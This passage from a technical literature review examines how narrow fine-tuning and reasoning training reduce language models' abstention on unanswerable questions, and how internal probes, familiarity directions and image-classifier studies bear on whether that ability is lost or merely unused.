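Shen and colleagues chose base models that already abstained well, so there was room for a large drop after fine-tuning. They checked this beforehand but don't report the base models' scores on the 187 questions, so the exact size of the drop is unknown.

The training data also discouraged abstention to an unusual degree. Every question had an answer that was new to the model, so each example trained it to reply confidently where the base model would have declined. The contract data used company names such as "Wnzatj SAS", which look much like the nonsense words in the test. A model that has memorised the address of Wnzatj SAS may learn to treat other strange names as answerable. The strange names can't be the whole explanation, though, because abstention also fell to zero with the news questions, which used real names.

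Models can memorise new facts and still abstain. When Shen and colleagues mixed examples of abstention into the training data, the models still learned the facts almost perfectly and abstained on 49% to 81% of the test questions. The added examples resembled the test, which probably helped. Even so, the result suggests that models stopped abstaining mainly because their training data contained no examples of it.

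Models keep more of this behaviour when the fine-tuning is more ordinary. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on general-knowledge or medical questions. The model still refused unanswerable questions 14 to 51 percentage points more often than answerable ones, depending on the test, so it must have refused at least 14% of the unanswerable questions on every test and at least 51% on one.

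### How training sets the default response

Experiments by Kang and colleagues help explain why Shen and colleagues' training data did so much harm. In one, on trivia, the labels on unfamiliar training questions determined whether the model abstained or guessed on new ones. A second experiment used multiple-choice questions with options A to D and isolated the effect better.

One model was fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions whose correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters. A second was trained on data with the same even spread for familiar questions, but for unfamiliar ones half the correct answers were B and half were C. Both models tended to predict the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over all four letters, and the second model's approached an even split between B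 and C. The unfamiliar training examples therefore determined what each model predicted on unfamiliar test questions, even though the letters contained no information about the subject.

On this account, all three of Shen and colleagues' datasets consisted of unfamiliar examples with specific answers, so a model trained on them learns to give a specific answer by default, such as a name or an address. "Ringo Starr", for example, is an incorrect answer of the right type.

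Kang and colleagues found the same pattern in reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own responses and training favours those that earn a higher reward. They compared two reward schemes:

| Response | First scheme | Second scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | +2 | +2 |
| Wrong answer | −3 | −3 |
| Abstention | −3 | 0 |

If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns an average of

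$$2p - 3(1-p) = 5p - 3$$

Under the first scheme, abstaining earns −3, so any guess earns at least as much. Under the second, abstaining earns 0, so answering has the higher expected reward only when $p$ is above 60%. Reinforcement learning can teach a model either to guess or to abstain. As questions became less familiar, the model trained with the first scheme guessed more and the one trained with the second abstained more.

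Kang and colleagues started from a model without any chat training, so their results show how a default response forms, not how a model loses an existing tendency to abstain. Shen and colleagues did study that loss, and they took their test questions from a different source than the training data, but they used only one kind of training data.

### Reasoning training

Developers often use reinforcement learning to make models better at mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. This favours guessing over abstaining, as the scoring of most benchmarks does.

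Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters this way on about 40,000 competition problems. This training is closer to real practice than memorising invented contracts, and it taught the models no new facts about the world. They tested the models on two sets of mathematics problems altered to be unanswerable and on SelfAware, which contains unanswerable factual questions such as where all aliens are located. After training, the models refused at most 8% of the mathematics problems and between 1% and 16% of the factual questions. Refusal rates fell by more than 80% in some cases.

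The SelfAware result is more relevant to a specialist model, because the model was trained on mathematics and stopped abstaining on general knowledge. It also shows that abstention can collapse without the memorisation in Shen and colleagues' experiments. In both cases, training never rewarded declining to answer.

In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) rewarded correct answers most, abstentions less and wrong answers not at all. They modified the training method because standard ones could produce a model that always abstained. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model trained with the most cautious setting gave wrong answers 8.9% of the time, compared with 79.1% when training rewarded only correct answers. The share of correct answers fell by 3.1 percentage points. So most of the guesses that the usual reward encouraged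 were wrong, and the model could learn to withhold them while losing few correct answers.

#### Results from AbstentionBench

AbstentionBench covers a wider range of questions. Kirichenko and colleagues combined 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, which they sorted into six types: unknown answers, false premises, outdated information, subjective questions, missing context and unclear intent. They tested 20 models and compared two reasoning models with the chat models they were built from. The reasoning models were on average 24% worse at abstaining, which appears to mean percentage points, since recall was 20 points lower in one pair and 28 in the other.

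The table also includes the last training stage of Tülu 3, a series of models whose developers released a copy after each stage. That stage used reinforcement learning on mathematics and on instructions that a program can check.

| Further training | Accuracy before → after (%) | Abstention recall before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B to DeepSeek R1 Distill | 78 → 81 | 66 → 46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B to s1.1 | 75 → 80 | 71 → 43 |
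| Tülu 3 70B, last stage | 79 → 79 | 67 → 66 |
| Tülu 3 8B, last stage | 74 → 75 | 53 → 51 |

The Tülu losses are tiny by comparison, so training on checkable answers doesn't always have a large effect. Earlier stages of Tülu's training mostly increased abstention. For the 70B model, abstention recall rose from 49% after pretraining to 57% after supervised fine-tuning and 67% after training on people's preferences. Some of that gain may come from overlap between the training data and the test, because Tülu was trained on examples from CoCoNot, which also supplies part of AbstentionBench.

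Broad fine-tuning can thus teach a model to abstain, and narrow fine-tuning can later undo this. But broad fine-tuning didn't improve abstention on every type of question. Tülu's abstention recall on questions with missing context dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest this may be because the training data had too few such questions.

The average also hides large differences between datasets. Across the models in the main comparison, recall ranged from nearly perfect on a small set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on MediQ, whose unanswerable questions ask for a medical judgement with all the information about the patient removed. The average is therefore a very poor guide to how often a model guesses about patients.

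#### Doubts in the reasoning, certainty in the answer

The reasoning models often wrote down doubts that should have led them to abstain, but answered anyway. One question asks for the speed of a ladder sliding down a wall, but omits the ladder's length and how fast its base is moving. In its reasoning, s1.1 repeatedly noted that information was missing. It tried several possible lengths, found that none fitted, and then chose one of the multiple-choice answers.

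When Kirichenko and colleagues counted doubts expressed in the reasoning as well as in the final answer, recall rose and precision fell. They also found that recall improved for both reasoning and chat models when a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's question) described when to abstain. These findings suggest that the loss is at least partly a change in how readily the model answers. They don't establish that a reasoning model distinguishes answerable from unanswerable questions as well as its base model does.

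The test procedure may have encouraged some answers. Kirichenko and colleagues limited the reasoning to about 4,000 tokens and then, for s1.1, added the words "Final Answer", which encourage an answer more than an objection. As they raised the limit from 512 tokens to 4,096, s1.1 became more accurate on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed level or got worse.

A small language model graded the responses and agreed with human judges on 88% of a sample. Its instructions included the label showing whether abstention was appropriate, which could have biased it, but the same bias would apply before and after fine-tuning. OpenAI's o1, another reasoning model, had a recall of 66%, close to the 69% of GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, so a reasoning model need not have low abstention. All of these models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to how often current ones abstain.

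### Forgetting facts is a different problem

Fine-tuning can also make a model forget facts and so give more wrong answers. In 2024, Gekhman and colleagues found that teaching a model new facts made it get some questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly. They called these errors hallucinations, which is also the word researchers use for answers a model invents when it should have abstained.

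In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment and reinterpreted the errors as forgetting. They tested Qwen2.5-1.5B many times on simple questions about people, places and works, and kept only the questions it always or never answered correctly. They then trained it on 8,000 known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, and tested it on other facts it had known before the training.

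Accuracy on those other facts rose to 93% while the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only on known facts, final accuracy was 95.8%, compared with 78.0% when they trained on both known and unknown facts. Fine-tuning on answered questions is therefore not enough to cause this kind of error.

They next looked for the cause by teaching the model invented places. Some had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", made from parts of Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". With a million new facts, the realistic names cost 39 points of accuracy on real places, while the codes cost no more than 4 points at any scale tested. With 10,000 facts, the loss grew steadily with the similarity between the model's internal representations of the invented places and those of real cities:

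| Type of invented name | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random code | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Name with two parts replaced by code | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Name with one part replaced by code | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Realistic name | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with similar old ones. For instance, a model that learns that Bergadena is in Greece may start to put Milan there too. A general habit of guessing can't easily explain the difference, because every version of the training taught the model equally to answer questions about unknown places.

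This is good evidence about forgetting, but it doesn't count against the guessing explanation for lost abstention. The model could correctly answer all the test questions before fine-tuning, so they didn't call for abstention. A model trained on a million coded places might still answer questions about Milan correctly but make up a country for a code that wasn't in its training data. The contract experiment by Shen and colleagues, which used equally strange company names, suggests that it would do this.

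#### More errors with the same awareness

A model that loses knowledge during fine-tuning can give more wrong answers even if it remains equally good at recognising which questions it can't answer. Suppose it can correctly answer 930 of 1,000 questions before fine-tuning and 780 afterwards, so the number it would get wrong rises from 70 to 220. If it abstains on 90% of those questions both before and after, it gives 22 wrong answers instead of 7.

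A model could also keep all its knowledge but stop abstaining, and it would score just as well on a test made only of questions it can answer. The 95.8% accuracy after training on known facts therefore doesn't show whether such training preserves abstention. It may do less damage because the model already answers these questions, so training need not make it much more likely to answer, and because, on Kang and colleagues' account, there are no unfamiliar examples to set a new default. But every training question still has an answer, and the main experiments by Kaplan and colleagues measured accuracy, not abstention.

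The model forgot less when the training data was more realistic. Kaplan and colleagues trained the same model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and responses in which new facts appear only incidentally. Its accuracy on facts it had known before training ended 2.6 points below its starting level and 7.4 points below the highest level any version reached during training.

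## Measurements inside the fine-tuned model

When a fine-tuned model makes up an answer where its base model would have said "I don't know", it may have lost the information that the question is unfamiliar, or it may still have that information but no longer use it. Researchers try to distinguish these cases by comparing the network's internal values before and after fine-tuning. Most of these measurements suggest that the information survives, but they come from a handful of models, and none of them tests inputs from well outside the model's specialist domain.

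### Two ways to read the features

A linear probe multiplies each of an input's features by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

$$p(x) = \sigma(w^\top h(x) + b)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The researcher fits $w$ and $b$ to labelled examples, such as answerable and unanswerable questions, and leaves the model unchanged. A probe this simple can do little computation of its own, so if it works on new examples, the features must already separate the two kinds of question along one direction, $w$.

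A researcher can train a new probe on the fine-tuned model or reuse one trained on the base model. If a new probe works, the information is still there, and if the old probe works too, the information also lies along much the same direction as before.

An even simpler method, the nearest-class-mean classifier, averages the features of some labelled examples of each class and assigns each new input to the class with the closest average. It doesn't use the head, so its accuracy depends only on the features. Like a probe, it needs labelled examples of the unfamiliar inputs, so the factory can't use it as its detector.

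### A classifier that stopped naming half its classes

The most detailed diagnosis comes from image classifiers. In *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*, Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) started with models that could recognise many classes. They fine-tuned all the weights on roughly half of those classes in a new domain, such as sketches instead of photographs, and tested the models on every class in that domain. The classification head kept its labels for the classes left out of fine-tuning.

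| Test images | Accuracy on tuned classes, before → after (%) | Accuracy on absent classes, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Drawings and other renditions of ImageNet classes | 23.5 → 81.3 | 23.8 → 3.5 |
| VTAB (eight varied datasets) | 59.3 → 86.4 | 57.4 → 39.1 |
| Office-Home (everyday objects in several styles) | 61.8 → 88.3 | 65.5 → 22.4 |

The models' features improved during fine-tuning, even though the models seem to have forgotten the absent classes. On the drawings, a nearest-class-mean classifier labelled 32.5% of the absent-class images correctly before fine-tuning and 50.5% afterwards. It chose among all the classes, including the tuned ones, so the absent classes had not simply merged with the tuned ones in feature space.

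#### Where the accuracy went

To find the fault, Mai and colleagues split the probability of an absent class $c$ into two factors:

$$p(c \mid x) = p(\text{absent} \mid x) \times p(c \mid \text{absent}, x)$$

$p(\text{absent} \mid x)$ is the probability that the image belongs to one of the absent classes, and $p(c \mid \text{absent}, x)$ is the probability of class $c$ once the tuned classes are ruled out.

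Suppose a classifier trained to recognise gloves and mugs is then fine-tuned on dents and scratches. Given a photograph of a glove, it produces logits of 6 for dent, 4 for scratch, 3 for glove and 0 for mug. If only the two classes absent from the fine-tuning data are compared, glove has a probability of 95%. But those two classes together have only 4% of the total probability, so the classifier labels the glove as a dent.

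The real models failed in the same way. When Mai and colleagues allowed only absent classes as answers, accuracy rose in the first few epochs and then held steady. During the same training, the total probability the models assigned to absent classes fell sharply, and a tuned class had the highest logit for most absent-class images.

Fine-tuning preserved the relations among absent classes because none of them had training examples, so their weights in the head changed in nearly the same direction. The logits of the correct absent class and its closest absent rival both fell, and the difference between them remained.

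This is close to the shifted constant described earlier. Adding a number $\gamma$ to every absent-class logit raises the log-odds of "absent" by exactly $\gamma$ for every image. In the glove example, $\gamma = 5$ raises the probability of the absent group from 4% to 87%, and glove keeps 95% of that group's probability. Mai and colleagues found that this kind of correction recovered much of the lost accuracy. They did not report an AUROC for how well $p(\text{absent} \mid x)$ separates the two groups, so it's unclear how much of the damage a constant explains.

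The problem is also harder for the factory's specialist model because its new head has labels only for scratches, dents and cracks, so there is no glove logit to raise.

#### When the features improve

Mai and colleagues offer a partial explanation for the better features. In a simple linear network, one training step with learning rate $\eta$ on $N$ examples changes the features of an absent-class image $x$ as follows:

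$$h(x) \leftarrow h(x) - \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i (x_i^\top x)\,\delta_i$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the features of training image $x_i$. The features of an absent-class image therefore move with those of the training images it most resembles. If sketches of dogs and sketches of wolves require much the same adjustment, training on dogs helps with both. The features of an image orthogonal to every training image don't move, as in the linear model that Kumar and colleagues analysed.

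On this explanation, much of the benefit comes from adapting to a new style, so a specialist model whose images look like those in pretraining might gain less. The overall improvement also shrank as the training classes became more alike. It was smaller when Mai and colleagues fine-tuned only on sketches of dogs, mammals or animals than when they used a random selection of classes. A real specialist model's training classes are usually closer to the dogs-only case.

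The results also depended on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. They held over a wide range of settings with plain stochastic gradient descent, but Adam and similar optimisers, which are standard for language models, caused noticeable damage when their settings were poorly chosen. Small learning rates avoided this damage.

Freezing the head turned out to be worse for the features than training it:

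| Weights trained | Nearest-class-mean accuracy on absent classes, drawings (%) | Office-Home (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 32.5 | 73.7 |
| All | 50.5 | 75.8 |
| All except the head | 36.3 | 69.5 |
| Head only | 32.5 | 73.7 |

Mai and colleagues suggest that training on only some classes creates pressure to lower the logits of the others. A network with a trainable head can lower them by changing the head, but one with a frozen head has to change its features. The same could happen in a language model when LoRA leaves the output layer fixed. Pressure to answer every question would then have to change the model's features, and a correction to the output would be less likely to undo that change.

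### Probes for unanswerable questions

Shi and colleagues looked for a similar split in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They fine-tuned it on HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that require combining several facts. This made the model much less likely to respond that it didn't know an answer. They then trained linear probes on its hidden states to separate answerable questions from ones with a false premise, taken from the FalseQA test.

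Probes trained on the specialist had high AUROCs at every layer. Probes trained on the base model also kept high AUROCs when applied to the specialist without retraining, after both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Shi and colleagues conclude that the specialist still distinguishes the two kinds of question and has lost only the ability to express the difference. They plot the AUROCs instead of listing them, so a small drop would be hard to see.

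A probe might succeed by detecting a question's wording rather than anything about the model's knowledge. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) compares similar probes with TF-IDF, a method that uses only the words in each question. The probes did far better on mathematics problems and on questions about a supplied passage, but in sets of known and unknown questions, wording alone separated the known from the unknown. If false-premise questions also have distinctive wording, a probe could rely on it. Because both models represent the words, such a probe would transfer easily from base model to specialist even if the specialist could no longer recognise questions outside its competence.

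#### What came back after 60 steps

Shi and colleagues also cite the speed of recovery as evidence. They retrained the specialist on examples that included "I don't know" responses, and its honesty on FalseQA rebounded sharply after only 60 weight updates. So little training seems unlikely to rebuild a lost ability from nothing, but it might be enough to teach a model to refuse more questions of every kind.

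Their main results can be used to check this for the same type of retraining. They include an F1 score for detecting unanswerable questions and the difference between the refusal rates for unanswerable and answerable questions. If a test contains equal numbers of each, both refusal rates can be calculated from these two figures. The table gives the approximate rates on that assumption, along with the sensitivity, $d'$.

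| Test | Unanswerable questions refused, before → after retraining (%) | Answerable questions refused, before → after retraining (%) | $d'$, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA (false premises) | 50 → 86 | 26 → 65 | 0.6 → 0.7 |
| NEC (invented concepts) | 24 → 98 | 10 → 89 | 0.6 → 0.8 |
| RefuNQ (altered ordinary questions) | 20 → 83 | 3 → 51 | 1.1 → 0.9 |

Retraining made the specialist much more likely to refuse, but hardly any better at choosing what to refuse. On FalseQA, F1 rose from 56.5% to 68.6%, but refusing every question would have scored about 67%. These results fit a shifted constant well, since retraining seems to have moved the constant back without changing $d'$ much. They are weak evidence that the specialist recovered a fine-grained ability to separate questions it can answer from those it can't.

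It is harder to judge whether fine-tuning had lowered $d'$. Shi and colleagues plot the decline in honesty during fine-tuning, but their main results table starts with the specialist and omits the base model, so a large permanent loss of sensitivity would look the same there as no loss.

Shi and colleagues' medical specialist is a poor example of successful specialisation. After fine-tuning on MedMCQA, a set of exam questions with four options each, it answered only 10.3% correctly, though random guessing would get 25%. They don't explain the figure in their main text. Perhaps the model had to write out each answer without seeing the options, or its responses often failed to match the expected format. The low score doesn't affect the probe results, which come from the HotpotQA specialist.

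### Known and unknown questions that merge

Shen and colleagues studied the fine-tuning runs that eliminated abstention and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They recorded Llama3-8B-Instruct's final-layer activation at the last token of each question and plotted the activations with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. They computed those directions from the 187 questions about invented things, then plotted three other groups of questions along them: those about well-known facts, the invented contracts and the invented authors.

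In the base model, the well-known facts were clearly separate from the contracts and authors. After full fine-tuning on the contracts, all three groups overlapped. It makes sense that the contracts overlapped with the well-known facts, since the model had just learned the contracts. But the model had never been trained on the authors, and they also overlapped with the well-known facts. LoRA reduced the separation in a similar way.

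The plots and the probe results are compatible. A plot of a few principal components shows the directions with the most variation, which needn't be the ones that separate known from unknown. Suppose the two groups have the same average and a standard deviation of 10 along each plotted direction, but along another direction their averages differ by 1 and each has a standard deviation of 0.2. The groups would overlap completely in the plot, but a probe using that other direction would have an AUROC above 99.9%. Shen and colleagues' choice of components makes their plots more likely to miss such a direction, because directions along which unanswerable questions differ from one another need not separate them from answerable ones.

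The final layer is also a poor place to look for unused information, because its activation directly determines the first word of the response. If a specialist begins every response with an answer, its final activations for known and unknown questions will tend to look alike, even if earlier layers distinguish them. In that case, the merged groups are partly another sign of the loss of abstention, not an explanation for it. Shen and colleagues also plotted the earlier layers, but used components from the same 187 questions.

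The specialists also differed. Shen and colleagues trained their model on facts it couldn't have known, and continued until it stopped abstaining altogether, while Shi and colleagues' specialist still refused some unanswerable questions. Shen and colleagues' more extreme training may have destroyed information that ordinary fine-tuning leaves intact.

#### Harmless movement

Large changes in a model's activations don't always mean lost information. Kaplan and colleagues measured how far a middle layer's representations of real places moved while a model learned 10,000 facts about invented places. Their measure, drift, is one minus the cosine similarity between a representation before and after training.

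Drift reached about 5% in the first epoch, whether the invented places had realistic names or random codes. It stayed at that level with codes, which reduced the model's accuracy on real places only slightly, but rose to about 11% with realistic names, which reduced accuracy far more. The initial 5% therefore seems to come mostly from learning the question format and to do little harm.

Kaplan and colleagues' mathematical account of the remaining drift resembles Mai and colleagues' formula. In both, training on a new item changes an old one in proportion to the overlap between their representations. This overlap improves the features of an absent class because the same visual adjustment can work for many classes, but it can overwrite a stored fact because each place requires a different answer.

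#### An experiment that could decide

The simplest useful experiment would be to run Shi and colleagues' probes on Shen and colleagues' specialists. A fuller version would fine-tune one base model both on invented facts and on an ordinary domain such as medicine. At several points during training, it would measure the AUROC of a probe carried over from the base model, of a new probe, and of the model's own log-odds of abstaining. The log-odds could come from the two logits that Nguyen and colleagues compared in models they hadn't fine-tuned.

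| Base model's probe | New probe | Model's own log-odds | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | The threshold has shifted |
| High | High | Low | Later layers no longer use the information |
| Low | High | Low | The information has moved to a different direction |
| Low | Low | Low | The information has gone, or a linear probe can't find it |

The test questions should come from inside and outside the new domain, and the answerable and unanswerable ones should have similar wording. A classifier that uses only the words in each question would show whether the two groups can still be told apart by wording alone.

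### Information that plays no part in behaviour

Even a perfect probe can't show that a model uses the information the probe detects. For example, a model's features for a factory photograph might reveal whether it was taken in the morning or the afternoon, because the light differs, even if the time of day doesn't affect the label. Similarly, a fine-tuned model's features might separate answerable from unanswerable questions along a direction that never influenced abstention, even in the base model. Fine-tuning could leave that direction intact and destroy the one that did influence abstention.

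Probes also can't detect every kind of ignorance. Cheang, Chan and colleagues argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling something, not whether its answer is true. When a model makes up an answer from strong associations learned in pretraining, its internal processing resembles real recall. So a probe might flag a question about an invented city but miss a confident error about a famous one.

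To find out whether a direction matters, researchers can change it and see how the model responds.

#### Directions that mark familiar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

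They then used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from many thousands. Across all four categories, some directions were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. One was active on "Yellow Submarine" and another on the invented song "Turquoise Submarine". The directions that best separated known from unknown names were in the middle layers.

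These directions also affected refusals. Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the "unknown" direction to its activations made it refuse almost every time, and altering its weights so that no layer could write to that direction greatly reduced refusals. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals slightly. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model. The added vectors were about twice the size of the activations.

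Ferrando and colleagues also traced part of the mechanism. When the model recalls a fact, later parts of the network normally attend to the name and copy information from it. The "unknown" direction reduced that attention, even for famous names.

The autoencoders were trained on the base model, before any chat training. Chat training therefore seems to have taught the model to refuse by connecting refusal to a familiarity signal it already had. If so, narrow fine-tuning could break that connection but leave the signal intact, which would fit what Shi and colleagues found.

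Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to have a related mechanism in which refusal is the default. Internal features that promote a "can't answer" response activate for any user request, and "known answer" features, which respond to familiar names or topics, suppress them. The model doesn't recognise the name Michael Batkin, and it apologises when asked which sport he plays. Artificially strengthening the "known answer" features makes it name a seemingly random sport instead. Recognising a name can also suppress refusal when the model lacks the requested fact. When asked for a paper by a well-known AI researcher, the model named one that other people had written.

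Narrow fine-tuning could damage such a mechanism by weakening the default to abstain for every question, which would act like a shift in a constant. It could also make the "known answer" features respond to unfamiliar names, and then changing the threshold would not fully restore abstention.

#### Following the directions through fine-tuning

No published study appears to have tracked these familiarity directions while a model was becoming a narrow specialist. The closest is *MoRFI*, in which Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026) studied the loss of facts. They fine-tuned three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on seven mixtures of facts, ranging from entirely known to entirely unknown. Then they searched a middle layer for sparse-autoencoder directions whose activity rose or fell steadily as the share of unknown facts increased.

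Changing just one of these directions recovered some of the lost accuracy. The table shows the best result for each model.

| Model | Trained on known facts (%) | Trained on unknown facts (%) | Trained on unknown facts, one direction changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.3 | 17.8 | 23.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 36.0 | 19.1 | 22.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 31.9 | 15.7 | 21.9 |

A single direction closed between about a fifth and two-fifths of the gap. Between 72% and 87% of the newly correct answers were also correct in the model trained on known facts. Dimakopoulos and colleagues conclude that some of the apparent forgetting is lost access to facts, because one change to the activations could hardly restore thousands of erased facts.

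However, the intervention did not restore the original state, because the most effective changes pushed the activations well past their levels in the model trained on known facts. The most useful directions were also often about geography, not familiarity in general. Two of those in Llama respond to places, and the recovered facts were mostly about countries and capitals. The models had no training in abstention, so the experiment can't show whether their familiarity signals survived. Researchers could test this by applying the same method to chat models, replacing the mixtures with increasing amounts of narrow training, and counting refusals as well as correct answers.

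## Comparisons of existing models and evidence from specialists in use

Most of the experiments so far tested a model, fine-tuned it and tested it again. Comparing existing models is quicker and can cover far more of them. It can show how common a failure is, or whether the failure tends to accompany high accuracy, but it rarely shows the cause. If a medical model with 8 billion parameters accepts more off-topic questions than a general model with 70 billion, narrow fine-tuning might be responsible, but so might the smaller size, different pretraining data or a training recipe the developer would have used for any subject.

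### Accuracy as a guide to rejection

If more accurate classifiers are also better at rejecting unfamiliar inputs, a specialist that improves at its own task will probably improve at rejection too. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) argued for such a link in *Open-Set Recognition*. They trained small networks on some of the classes in standard image datasets and used AUROC to measure how well the networks separated those classes from others. Across the datasets and three training methods, accuracy and AUROC had a linear correlation of 0.95.

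They then tested ready-made ImageNet models of several designs on categories the models had no label for. The correlation was 0.88 when those categories closely resembled the known ones and 0.63 when they didn't. It was at least 0.99 on both tests among the ResNets, a family of convolutional image networks.

Vaze and colleagues explain the link through calibration. With unlimited data, the usual training loss is lowest when a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A more accurate model may therefore also be better calibrated, which would make its low confidence a better sign of a new class. But this calibration concerns only inputs from the known classes, so even a perfectly calibrated fault classifier could be highly confident that a glove is a dent.

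Krumpl and colleagues found a much weaker link between accuracy and OOD detection when they varied only the training recipe. They tested each of 56 ImageNet-trained ResNet-50s with 21 detection methods on eight OOD datasets. Detection improved with accuracy up to the original ResNet-50's 76.19%, with a rank correlation of 0.38. The correlation was −0.082 above that level and 0.04 across all the models.

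The rising part consists mostly of models with adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network and usually lowers accuracy. Above the baseline, the training method matters far more than the resulting accuracy. The table gives some of the averages Krumpl and colleagues report for individual models.

| Training recipe | Accuracy (%) | AUROC (%) | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong adversarial training | 56.15 | 74.45 | 71.33 |
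| Original ResNet-50 | 76.19 | 89.07 | 42.05 |
| AugMix (blends altered copies of an image) | 77.63 | 89.72 | 40.78 |
| CutMix (pastes part of one image into another) | 78.62 | 79.65 | 58.89 |
| TorchVision 2 (many changes together) | 80.92 | 74.33 | 62.90 |

TorchVision 2 was the most accurate of the 56 models, but an adversarially trained model with accuracy 25 points lower had about the same AUROC. AugMix and CutMix differed by one point in accuracy but ten points in AUROC.

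Accuracy and detection are linked partly because softmax confidence separates ID images from OOD ones less well when the ID images are misclassified. Its average AUROC was 90.72% for correctly classified ID images and 67.70% for misclassified ones. The overall AUROC is the average of these two figures, weighted by accuracy, so if both stayed the same, raising accuracy from 60% to 80% would raise the overall AUROC from about 81.5% to about 86.1%. This can't be the whole explanation, because detection rose and then fell in the same way when Krumpl and colleagues counted only correctly classified images.

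The best detector also depended on the recipe. The recipe alone explained about 10% of the variation in AUROC and the detection method 7%, while the pairing of the two explained 21%. A score that worked well on the base model may therefore work poorly on the specialist.

The two studies may be less opposed than they look. Vaze and colleagues compared networks of different designs and sizes, so much of the extra accuracy probably came from more capable networks, whereas Krumpl and colleagues kept the network fixed. According to Krumpl and colleagues, a later paper by Wang, Vaze and Han, *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024), found a negative correlation on large benchmarks among models trained with examples of outliers.

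Neither study concerns narrow fine-tuning, and most of the models had no earlier general training to lose. The closest to a specialist is a vision transformer that Vaze and colleagues tested after its developers had pretrained it on a wider set of ImageNet categories and fine-tuned it on the thousand. It departed from the trend, and Vaze and colleagues point out that it had the advantage of having seen some of the "unseen" categories in pretraining. Most specialists have the same advantage, but Vaze and colleagues did not test the transformer before its fine-tuning, so the result can't show how much of the advantage survived.

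### How a training recipe can weaken one score

The poor result for TorchVision 2 is fairly clearly due to its training recipe, which has many additions designed to raise accuracy. TorchVision 2 is the second set of weights in Torchvision, a widely used library of ready-made image models. Xiong, Xu and Yao (2025) compared the library's two versions of ResNet-50 in *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection*. They also retrained the last layer of version 2 without the suspect additions, leaving its features unchanged. The table shows AUROC for three scores. ASH trims and rescales the features before computing a score from the logits.

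| Score | Version 1 (%) | Version 2 (%) | Version 2, last layer retrained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest logit | 83.02 | 72.84 | 83.08 |
| ASH | 83.97 | 53.53 | 81.70 |
| Nearest neighbour | 80.64 | 79.91 | 79.91 |

With ASH, version 2 was barely better than chance, while the nearest-neighbour score hardly changed. The features had therefore kept most of the information, and the damage was mainly in how the last layer turned them into logits. The FPR95 of the largest logit rose from 53.02% to 84.75% between versions, and retraining brought it down only to 63.11%.

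To find the cause, Xiong and colleagues trained smaller networks from scratch and added one part of the recipe at a time. Label smoothing and mixup caused most of the harm. Label smoothing lowers the training target for the correct label from 100% to something like 90% and spreads the rest over all the labels. Mixup blends two images and trains the network to predict a matching blend of their labels. Longer training and changes to the images alone had little effect.

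Label smoothing and mixup lower the largest logit by a greater proportion for ID images than for OOD ones, so that logit separates the two less well. Suppose the largest logit is 10 for an ID image and 7 for an OOD image. If the first falls by 40% and the second by 10%, they become 6 and 6.3, and the OOD image now looks more familiar. Subtracting 3 from both would have kept the ID image ahead.

The finding also conflicts with the advice of Vaze and colleagues, who recommended label smoothing as one way to improve a classifier's accuracy and, through it, the ability to reject unfamiliar inputs. Comparisons between a base model and a specialist can therefore confuse the effects of the training method with those of narrow data. If an engineer fine-tunes a factory classifier with label smoothing and detection gets worse, the cause may be the label smoothing rather than the narrowness of the factory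 data.

### A medical model and its general counterpart

One comparison of language models comes closer to a before-and-after test. In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, Keng and Sun (2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with UltraMedical, which they treat as the same model fine-tuned on medical text. The models chose the definition of a medical term from five options and judged whether a term in a patient's record was jargon that a layperson would not understand. The last three rows of the table cover only the cases where one model was right and the other wrong.

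| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | UltraMedical |
|---|---|---|
| Correct definitions (chance is 20%) | 76.1% | 74.1% |
| Correct judgements of jargon (chance is 50%) | 58.8% | 53.1% |
| Ordinary terms it wrongly called jargon | 1 | 367 |
| Jargon it wrongly called ordinary | 196 | 1 |
| Average gap between the two answers' logits when wrong | 1.64 | 3.04 |

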